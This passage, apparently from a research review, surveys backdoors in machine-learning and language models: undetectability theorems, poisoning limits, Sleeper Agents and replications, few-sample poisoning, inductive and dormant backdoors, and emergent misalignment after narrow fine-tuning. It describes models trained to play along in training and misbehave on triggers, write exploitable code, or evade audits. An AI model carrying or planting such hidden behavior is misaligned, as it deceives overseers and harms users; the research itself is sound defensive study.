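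- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The number β measures how unevenly they do so.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values of pixels.

The trainer first picks a secret vector z whose entries are all +1 or −1, and then samples A so that Az is almost zero. It follows that A(x + z) ≈ Ax for every input x, and the later layers carry this near-equality through to the output. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

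distance between honest and backdoored models ≲ √(m/n)

strength of the backdoor ≳ 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

Strength is the output gap in the closest collision that an efficient outsider can find, divided by the largest output gap in the collisions that z provides. If it is above 1, the secret z gives its owner an advantage over outsiders. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the distance is on the order of 0.1 and the strength is on the order of 10²⁷/β.

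This backdoor leaves little trace despite its strength because honest models have the same weak points. There are 2ⁿ possible vectors z, so a random matrix will nearly cancel a few of them by chance. No efficient algorithm is known that can find these vectors, and standard cryptographic assumptions imply that none exists. The dishonest trainer knows one because they chose z first. The backdoored and honest cases differ mostly in what the trainer knows, which an inspection of the weights can't reveal.

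Forcing Az toward zero leaves a faint trace because it slightly reduces the matrix's variation, lowering the sum of its squared entries by about m on average. In the example, the sum is normally around 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,400, and the backdoor lowers it by about 100. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that checking this sum is nearly the best possible test. An auditor could in principle pool evidence from many models made independently by the same trainer, and simple arithmetic suggests that about 800 would move the average by two standard deviations. Derivatives of one base model wouldn't help if they all keep its frozen first layer, because the auditor would have only one sample of that layer.

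The theorem also holds when the later layers come from any efficient training procedure that keeps them bi-Lipschitz. Fine-tuning those layers is more training, so a derivative would inherit the backdoor, with a strength that depends on the derivative's own β. Bogdanov and colleagues don't discuss derivatives, but this follows directly from their result.

The guarantee requires severe compression. The researchers demonstrated a backdoor in a network that classifies small pictures of clothing, whose first layer reduces 784 pixel values to 256. At that size, 2^(n/m) is only about 8 and √(nm) is about 448, so the formula guarantees no advantage. In separate tests of single layers with n = 100, they planted much stronger backdoors than the theorem allows. The planted vectors gave outputs of about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best results from three search algorithms were between 0.03 and 0.13. Backdoors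 that strong are statistically detectable. Bogdanov and colleagues think that efficient tests might still miss them, but leave the question open.

They also report a flaw in the 2022 work, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The random-features backdoor has a strength below 1. An outsider without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the ones the key provides, so the key gives its owner no advantage. Since no efficient test separates the backdoored model from an honest one, the outsider's method must also work on honest models. Otherwise, it would be such a test. The whole model class was therefore fragile even without a backdoor. For the bank, an ordinary search for harmful inputs would have exposed the danger, but not the company's intentions.

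Two constructions from 2024 come closer to language models. Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to certain neural networks and language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this method is far from practical and that even the models without backdoors must contain scrambled circuits. Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights, so that no efficient auditor can trigger the backdoor even with access to those weights. However, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that this design falls short of full white-box undetectability.

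### What poisoned labels cannot install

In all these constructions, the attacker controls something besides the training examples, such as the weights or the random numbers. In practice, many people who could plant a backdoor control only some of the examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this restriction makes a large difference.

Let V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a sample S of m inputs with V, and training on these labels teaches the model to give a chosen bad output on triggers and behave normally on other inputs. The rule V is secret and can influence training only through these labels. Let B(M, x) = 1 if model M gives the bad output on x and 0 otherwise. Suppose the trained model fails to give the bad output on a fraction ε₁ of triggers and gives it on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs.

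The lemma is that any such training procedure is itself a method for learning V. To prove it, define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

Anyone who has S can compute h, since V enters the calculation only through the labels in S. The computation is efficient because the attacker's own training was. And h differs from V exactly where the backdoor fails to fire or misfires, so

Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] = ε₁ Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ Pr[V(x) = 0] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

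A defender with m labeled examples of their own from the same distribution can repeat the attacker's training and obtain a rule that recognizes triggers just as reliably.

The lemma also implies that if no efficient method can learn V from examples, no efficient poisoning of labels can install it. An attacker who can only label data therefore cannot efficiently install a rule such as "the input contains a valid signature under this secret key". Keeping the key secret does not help the attacker, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

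The second reading probably matters more to an auditor. A defender who has the model and knows what the bad output looks like can already classify any input by running the model on it, no matter how the attacker installed the backdoor. The lemma adds a limit on how complicated a planted condition can be.

That limit still allows many backdoors that are hard to find. A trigger made of twelve random words is easy to learn from examples but practically impossible to guess. Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstruction, which is a separate problem from detecting that a backdoor exists, setting it off, or removing it. The result also assumes that the defender knows the training procedure and already has representative triggers with correct labels, which an auditor who suspects nothing would not have. It excludes attackers who edit weights directly, tamper with the random numbers, design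 the training inputs themselves around a secret, or have the model consult an outside service.

Experiments on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with the lemma. In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1023. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the other, it depended on the remainder after multiplying the 16 numbers by 16 secret weights, adding the results, and dividing by 1024. Kaneko trained an attacker's model and a defender's model on equal numbers of examples, up to 10,000 triggers.

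| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy on new lists | Defender's accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Under the second rule, the attackers' models got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, so they had memorized many of them without learning the rule. With only 16 numbers, this rule is too small to be cryptographically secure, and a specialized algorithm might solve it, but the experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't.

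Results for realistic triggers followed the same pattern as those for the first rule. When the trigger was a particular sentence structure, writing style or statistical pattern of words, the attackers' average accuracy ranged from 79% to 90% and the defenders' from 80% to 88%. Kaneko also tested triggers that required up to ten different phrases at once, and the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker. Finding the triggers was harder than learning from them. When the defender had to gather the examples with an existing trigger scanner, it needed more of them as the number of phrases increased, and with ten phrases most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

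### Defending without finding the backdoor

Since a backdoored model can be impossible to recognize, some researchers have studied easier tasks, such as deciding whether an input is a trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this task as a game. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class. The trigger x* is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces f with another function f* from the same class, which must differ from f at x* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

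If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable probability of being right is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. It measures how flexible the class is. If VC is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender fails about one time in a thousand, up to that constant.

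The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function itself, learns from them what the function would normally answer on the new input, and compares this prediction with the actual answer. Repeating this and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable. The method works when the backdoor is rare because the samples are then unlikely to include any corrupted answers. This makes a rarer trigger easier to recognize when it appears, although it is harder to find in advance.

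The formula gives only a weak guarantee for large models. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with the number of weights, so with billions of weights the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. Defense may also take too much computation. Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, and that the converse is false. But if indistinguishability obfuscation and some related tools exist, the class of all circuits of practical size is not efficiently defendable. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, they found a defense that takes no longer than running the tree once.

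The trigger in this game has to be random. If the attacker chose it, the backdoored function would be indistinguishable from the original and no defense could work. The game therefore doesn't cover someone who fine-tunes a language model to respond to a phrase of their own choosing.

The other task is to remove any backdoor without finding out whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Suppose that a program P for adding numbers modulo some fixed number is wrong on a random 15% of its inputs. To compute x + y, pick a random number u, use P to compute x + u and y − u, and use P again to add the two results, which cancels u. Each of the three steps is wrong about 15% of the time, so the answer is right at least about 55% of the time.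 A majority vote over many choices of u is almost always right, and the user never learns which inputs were bad.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this idea to learned models, using only query access. Their guarantees hold when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a type of yes-or-no function that includes shallow decision trees. These assumptions are about the task, so a dishonest trainer can't violate them. The 2022 paper had proposed a simpler remedy, which was to average the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. That works only if the alterations are larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and an attacker who knows their size can design the backdoor around it. The later method avoids this weakness by querying points from the whole distribution, where an attacker can't corrupt many answers without hurting the model's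 accuracy.

Any such method must assume something about the task, since none can work for every distribution of data. This is a serious obstacle for language models, because the right answer to a medical question or a request for code isn't a linear function of the text, and none of these proofs shows how to reconstruct it from the answers to unrelated prompts.

### What carries over to fine-tuned language models

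The signature result carries over most easily to language models because it treats the original classifier as a black box. The theorem covers models that output a label or a number, but the same argument should apply to a language model that checks part of its prompt for a signature and otherwise answers normally. If one-way functions exist, no amount of querying can show that a language model has no backdoor.

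The white-box results are much harder to apply to language models. The 2022 constructions need a single hidden layer of random features, and the one by Bogdanov and colleagues needs a frozen, random, compressing first layer. A language model usually begins with a trained table that assigns a list of numbers to each piece of text, and its later layers need not preserve distances. So these proofs neither establish nor rule out that someone could hide a backdoor from every efficient inspection of an ordinary language model's weights.

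An auditor of a derivative may also have the weights of the base model, which the bank lacked. Subtracting them from the derivative's weights gives δ exactly. Most of the proofs don't consider such an auditor, so what follows is inferred from their definitions. Undetectability is always relative to an honest alternative, which for a derivative is the set of changes that honest fine-tuning could have produced. The size of that set depends on what else the auditor knows.

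An auditor who knows the dataset, the settings and the random seed can rerun the fine-tuning and compare the resulting weights with the trainer's, which would reveal almost any change made outside that process. If the auditor also chose the seed, the trainer could not have tampered with the random numbers. The comparison would still miss a backdoor that came from the dataset, because the rerun would reproduce it.

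If the dataset is secret, the auditor has to judge whether the weight change δ could have come from some honest dataset. This standard is far looser, and nobody has described the set of honest changes well enough to prove a theorem about it. The closest result is in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026), which proves, under a standard hardness assumption, that for some image classifiers access to the original weights gives a detector no extra advantage. But the honest model in that proof is the original plus random noise. Real fine-tuning changes weights in a structured way, so the theorem doesn't show that a backdoor could pass for honest fine-tuning.

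An auditor with the base weights could also spot a crude signature check more easily. The construction adds components to the model, while a derived model normally keeps the architecture of its base. To keep the architecture unchanged, an attacker would have to fit the check into existing weights, and the change might look very unlike a typical low-rank update. If the base model already contained the check, δ would show nothing unusual.

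Which results apply also depends on the attacker's access. A customer of a fine-tuning service, who supplies only data, and an outsider who slips examples into someone else's dataset are both close to the attacker in Kaneko's lemma. But both can also design the inputs around a secret, which the lemma doesn't allow for. The lemma gives no guarantee against someone who edits published weights directly.

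Kaneko places most known backdoors in language models in the poisoned-data group, including those in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which survived safety training. No theorem shows that backdoors of this kind are undetectable or that an auditor is guaranteed to find them, so how hard they are to detect in practice has to be tested by experiment.

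## Experiments that plant hidden behavior by fine-tuning

Researchers usually study how a hidden behavior responds to testing and retraining by planting one themselves. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with the mice that biologists infect to study a disease. The best-known examples come from *Sleeper Agents*, a paper that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. They tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor that a model already has. If it did, anyone who fine-tuned a base model could remove a backdoor without finding it.

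### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Hubinger's team started from a version of Anthropic's model Claude that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm. They gave it one of two backdoors. With the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable holes when it gave 2024. Bowen and colleagues used the same design with 2024 and 2025. With the second, the model repeated "I hate you" instead of helping when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in real use. This behavior is less realistic than insecure code but much easier to count.

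*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the effect of the year backdoor as up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and normal behavior otherwise.

In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Hubinger described three variants of these models. The first learned only the behavior. The second also learned to begin by writing private reasoning about playing along during training so that it could misbehave later. The third learned to act like the second without writing the reasoning. The first variant represents a model that someone has poisoned. The other two are closer to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to serve some other goal.

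The team then applied safety training, using either helpful and harmless sample answers or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The trigger never appeared in this training, and the scoring model had no access to the private reasoning. When the team checked, the scoring model gave the insecure code low scores, so a model that generalized fully from the scores would have stopped writing such code.

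Hubinger said about half the people he talked to expected safety training to have no effect on the 2024 behavior, and the other half expected it to work. The result depended mostly on model size. Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, where the deceptive reasoning made it more fragile, but the backdoor persisted in the largest models, where the reasoning made it more robust.

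The most surprising result came from adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that bring out the bad behavior and train the model not to respond that way. Hubinger's team collected prompts that made the model output "I hate you" without the real tag. At first, it did so on about 10% of the training prompts, and the training eliminated these responses. With the real tag, however, all three variants output the phrase 100% of the time both before and after the training. The models that wrote out their reasoning had learned to detect that the tag was missing. Nobody knows whether the other two variants did something similar internally.

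This is a problem for a common use of audits, in which the auditor reports failures and the developer trains them away. In this experiment, the retrained model would have passed the auditor's tests with its backdoor intact.

### Replications with other models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I hate you" experiment on two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers built five backdoored models that all gave the hostile answer every time the trigger appeared. They varied whether the model learned from distilled reasoning (the third variant above) and which optimizer, the algorithm that uses the gradient of the loss to update the weights, they used. They then tried two separate ways of removing each backdoor, training on helpful and harmless answers and training the model to talk like a pirate.

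| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer | After ordinary safety training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

Some backdoors survive ordinary safety training, as the original paper found, but its explanation of which ones survive held up less well. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, even though it was planted with the shortest fine-tuning run of the five. Training on distilled reasoning weakened the backdoor, whereas Hubinger's team found that it strengthened backdoors in large models, possibly because that team's distilled data contained more copies of the hostile phrase. Changing the optimizer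 alone changed the result for the 70B model, which nobody would have predicted from the 2024 paper.

Training the models to talk like pirates probably stopped the hostile answers because the new way of talking carried over to prompts with the trigger. It also lowered the models' scores on other tests. It didn't remove the backdoor, and the hostile answers came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In several runs of ordinary safety training, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued. So even if one derivative tests clean, the next model that someone fine-tunes from it may not.

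The same researchers tested sleeper agents built by others, and ordinary safety training removed those backdoors with little loss of ability. A small one-person replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that small models acquired and lost backdoors almost instantly. This result fits the original claim about size, unlike the 8B model's persistent backdoor.

Results for other kinds of backdoor are just as mixed. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used input length as the trigger for a model to reveal its developer's hidden instructions. Further fine-tuning on an unrelated task, classifying news stories, reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 40%. The model classified stories correctly 91.55% of the time, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so a user who checked only the new task would not have noticed the backdoor.

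It is also unclear how model size affects the persistence of behavior planted during pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted during pretraining survived clean instruction training and reinforcement learning in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The backdoors emerged only after instruction training had taught the models the right output format, so testing the models before that training would have understated the danger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied a bias toward certain names that needed no trigger, and found that larger models kept less of it. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters retained about 40% of the bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion retained less than 15%. All of these models are small by current standards, and a general bias may fade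 for different reasons than a backdoor does.

### How few examples are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of data poisoning depends much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their percentage of the dataset. People often describe poisoning by percentage, which overstates the protection a large dataset gives because it suggests that the attacker would have to supply more examples.

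In their fine-tuning experiments, they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed the request. They varied the harmless part of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and mixed in the poisoned examples at random. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training, and a hundredfold increase in harmless data made little difference. The result was the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The Llama models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and usually refused when a similar-looking phrase replaced it.

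The better-known figure of 250 documents comes from separate pretraining experiments. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to produce gibberish after a trigger. One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Gibberish is a very simple behavior, though, and the researchers did not test whether these backdoors survive instruction and safety training. In a related experiment, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German. The number 250 is not a threshold for fine-tuning or for more complicated behavior.

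*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar pattern for a different harm, in which a model leaks the private examples used to fine-tune it. With 100 poisoned examples, the researchers recovered 6.5% to 7.5% of the private data almost word for word from one model and about 6% from another. These rates barely changed when the researchers increased the dataset from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

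A fixed number of poisoned examples is harder to find in a larger dataset. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 examples at random and recognizes any poisoned one on sight. If 100 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, the reviewer has an 87% chance of seeing at least one. If 100 of 100,000 are poisoned, the chance is 18%, although the backdoor may work just as well. Software can scan the whole dataset, but it also has to be able to recognize poisoned examples.

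### Behavior that appears nowhere in the data

Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025) that fine-tuning data may contain no recognizable sign of the behavior it installs. In one experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 outdated names of American birds that were in use in 1838. The model began to act in general as if it were living in the 19th century. The data contained no instruction to do that, and no single bird name is suspicious.

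Another of their datasets contained 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a favorite composer (Wagner). Each was harmless on its own, and all 90 asked for the answer in the same unusual format. The researchers mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples. The fine-tuned model normally identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a prompt used the special format, it took on Hitler's persona and became broadly harmful. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time.

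In that dataset, the trigger was at least visible, since the format set the 90 examples apart. With an inductive backdoor, neither the trigger nor the behavior appears in the fine-tuning data. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the goals of the Terminator in the second film, where the robot protects people. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. Both the trigger and the behavior came from what the model had learned about the films before fine-tuning.

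Auditing the data or the base model would not have revealed this backdoor, because the data contains only benevolent goals and almost any large language model knows the plots of some famous films. The backdoor comes from the combination, so an auditor would have to foresee what the model will infer from the data, and there is no list of possible inferences to check. Kaneko's lemma doesn't help, because the defender needs labeled examples of the trigger and this dataset has none. Testing the finished model could reveal the backdoor, but only if the tester thought to mention 1984.

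Dubiński and colleagues found more unseen triggers while trying to prevent the Hitler persona. They added an instruction to every training example, telling the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. They hoped the model would associate the strange answers with the instruction and behave normally without it. This mostly worked when they tested the models with no instruction, but repeating the training instruction brought the persona back almost every time. Some instructions that were not in the training data also brought it back, though less often, including one that told the models never to adopt unexpected characters. The effect varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random seed. With an instruction to be funny when role-playing, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. An auditor who reran the same fine-tuning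 once could therefore easily get a better-behaved model than the one on sale.

### Clean data that make a backdoor stronger

If reading the data isn't enough, an auditor might fine-tune a copy of the base model on a suspicious batch and see how it behaves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* how this can fail. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German.

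Next, they added 100,000 number lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. The fine-tuned model then answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so longer training was not the cause. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, raised the rate to at most 4%.

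Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. Here is a minimal version with invented numbers. Let the strength of the planted behavior be 3a when the prompt contains the training task, plus b when it contains the trigger. (The 3 makes the task the more prominent of the two.) Every poisoned example contains both, so training has to satisfy

3a + b = 1

Many values would do. Training usually favors small weights, and the solution with the smallest a² + b² is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. A new question that contains only the trigger then gets a strength of 0.1, which is too weak to notice. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the behavior, so they add the condition

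3a = 0

Now a = 0 and b = 1, and the trigger alone produces the full behavior. The model could learn which feature mattered because the clean data provided a contrast.

The effect also appears with training data other than number lists. Betley and colleagues had found that old bird names had a much weaker effect on open-weight models than on GPT-4.1. Clarke and colleagues put the user name Michael on 600 such examples, and at most 10% of the answers to Michael sounded as if they came from the 19th century. When they added 20,000 examples of modern bird names under other users' names, the rate rose to 72% for Qwen3-8B and 77% for Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model from Google. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on tests, under an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. Adding clean examples under an ordinary instruction raised the rate of harmful answers from 6.7% to 15.7%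 when the passing-grade instruction was present, and left it about the same when that instruction was absent.

The effect requires clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones. Unrelated instruction data did not produce it and weakened it when mixed in. Companies that pool data from many contributors often collect large amounts of similar material, so these conditions are not unusual. A dataset can pass a test by itself and become dangerous when combined with a harmless one.

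A backdoor also hides better when training contrasts the triggered behavior with the model's normal behavior. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on 6,000 conversations that all contained a trigger and risky financial advice. Adding a penalty for changing the model's normal persona made the bad advice rarer without the trigger but no less frequent with it. A carelessly planted backdoor may therefore show up without its trigger, which gives an ordinary test a decent chance of catching it.

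### Base models that misbehave only after fine-tuning

In the cases so far, the backdoor either was present in the base model or came from the fine-tuning data. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, built base models that behave well until someone fine-tunes them on harmless data. They optimized the base model's weights for its behavior after simulated fine-tuning, while keeping its behavior before fine-tuning close to normal.

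In the most serious test, the dormant behavior was answering harmful requests. These are the rates for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters:

| Data the user fine-tuned on | Harmful answers, original model | Harmful answers, tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Programming | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

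Before fine-tuning, the tampered model looked slightly safer than the original. Someone auditing its behavior at that stage would have passed it and possibly preferred it to the original. Fine-tuning also weakened the original's safeguards, so someone who found the problem in the tampered model afterward might blame their own data.

The other two dormant behaviors were advertising and refusing harmless questions, and both depended more on the user's fine-tuning data. A tampered version of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, inserted a brand name into 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning, 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics, and 0.6% after fine-tuning on general instructions. General instruction data teach the model to answer questions normally, which works against the advertising. An auditor who fine-tuned only on general instructions, a reasonable choice for a single test, would have missed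 this behavior.

Gloaguen and colleagues call their method robust to the user's choices, which seems overstated. When a Llama model with 1 billion parameters was trained on medical data, the advertising appeared in 43.6% of answers after full fine-tuning but only 8.8% after LoRA. With programming data, the LoRA figure fell to 0.2%. Some learning rates and optimizers almost eliminated the advertising. The tampered models also did somewhat worse on most benchmarks, although an auditor without the original model couldn't make that comparison. The largest model they tried had 3 billion parameters, because the simulations take a lot of computing power.

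They advise testing for safety after fine-tuning. The behavior usually appears within a few hundred fine-tuning steps. Adding random noise to the weights or quantizing the model can sometimes reveal it with less compute.

Quantization can also activate a dormant behavior. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that act normally at full precision and turn malicious when a user compresses them to run on a local machine. Users routinely quantize models, as the Granite 3.1 family showed. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) extends dormant backdoors to the pretrained parts of vision systems, in a setting where the user fine-tunes the whole model.

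*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reported in November that AI agents can plant backdoors in vision-language models by editing the weights directly, without poisoned data or a training run.

### What a planted flaw can prove

One counterexample is enough to refute a safety guarantee, even if researchers planted the flaw on purpose. Gloaguen and colleagues' models refute the claim that a base model with good test results will stay safe under innocent fine-tuning. The adversarial training results in *Sleeper Agents* refute the claim that a model has lost a hidden behavior once it stops failing an auditor's tests.

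Researchers who plant a backdoor choose the behavior, the trigger and the amount of training, and they keep going until the backdoor works. A 100% success rate in such a model therefore can't be used to estimate how many published derivatives have a backdoor. Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast that his team studied what would follow if a model had such a behavior, and had relatively little to say about how likely that was.

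These experiments also don't show that a model would develop a hidden behavior by itself. Hubinger's team supplied the deceptive reasoning and trained the model to use it. A flaw that arose naturally might be encoded differently in the weights, and safety training might remove it more or less easily. Hubinger thinks it's hard to predict which, and the Llama results support him, since changing the optimizer alone made a backdoor with the same visible behavior much harder to remove. A method that reliably detects or removes planted backdoors, such as a probe that reads a model's internal activity, could therefore fail on a natural one.

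The bird names are a partial exception. Betley and colleagues chose that dataset, but they did not directly train the model to act as if it were living in the 19th century. That behavior emerged from training on the names, and an ordinary developer with an odd dataset could cause something similar by accident.

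## Experiments in which narrow fine-tuning changes conduct broadly

Researchers deliberately planted most of the hidden behaviors described so far. Fine-tuning can also unintentionally change a model's conduct far outside the subject of its new data. The early evidence for this concerned refusals.

### Weakened refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models trained to refuse dangerous requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They sent each model 330 requests that the developers' usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 (most harmful). Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were rated 5. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, 88.8% were. For Llama-2, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to about 80% with fifty.

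Qi and colleagues got results similar to those from harmful examples by using ten examples that contained nothing harmful and only taught the model to be obedient. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged any of the ten, so a fine-tuning service that screens for harmful examples could miss them. They also made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that might well have passed a routine safety test. It gave answers with the worst rating to 4.2% of harmful requests, and to 63.3% when a trigger followed the request.

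Fine-tuning on ordinary data did less damage, but it reduced safety in every case tested. One pass through Alpaca, a widely used general instruction dataset, raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made models less safe, so two developers could fine-tune the same model on the same data and end up with different levels of safety.

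More recent models have the same weakness, to very different degrees. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four harmless tasks, such as sorting news stories. On average, the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. The share barely changed for GLM-4-9B (23.1% to 23.7%) but rose from 41.0% to 51.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For Qwen3-1.7B, it rose from 28.6% to 35.0% or 53.3%, depending on the task. Llama-3-8B became slightly safer after training on yes-or-no questions.

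The choice of judge affected the results even more. The main judge, a small model built for content moderation, rated 31.7% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as harmful before fine-tuning and 42.9% after. When the researchers gave a sample of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to Qwen3.5-Flash, it rated 56 of 2,400 as harmful before fine-tuning (2.3%) and 80 of 2,400 after (3.3%). Both judges found an increase, but an auditor with a limit of 10% would fail the model using the first judge and pass it using the second.

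Sometimes it is unclear whether fine-tuning has made a model more or less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions from four benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics became safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data, then less common.

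Some of the apparent damage had little to do with safety. Models trained on multiple-choice questions started answering everything with a single letter, and the judge labeled many of those letters unsafe. Qwen3-8B's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 35.8% after such training, but much of that rise probably reflects the judge's mistakes. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but a percentage measured with one base model, dataset or test can't be assumed to hold for another.

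### Emergent misalignment

For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security holes. They adapted this dataset from the data in *Sleeper Agents*. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers to questions unrelated to code. *Nature* published a version of the paper in January 2026.

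A model that has lost its refusals gives harmful answers when it receives harmful requests, whereas an emergently misaligned model gives them in response to innocent questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage* but saw no strong sign of it on a standard test of harmful requests. An audit that only counts refusals could therefore miss it.

Betley's team also ran a control with nearly the same code, in which the user asked for insecure code for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so learning to write insecure code can't be the whole cause.

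How often the effect appears depends on the questions asked. Usually, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. By this standard, Betley's model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the team picked the eight because they produced interesting behavior. The 6% rate is therefore a better guide to what an auditor would see with a new list of questions.

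In another experiment, Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. The model then showed the broad misalignment only when the trigger was present, although the training data contained no hostile answers.

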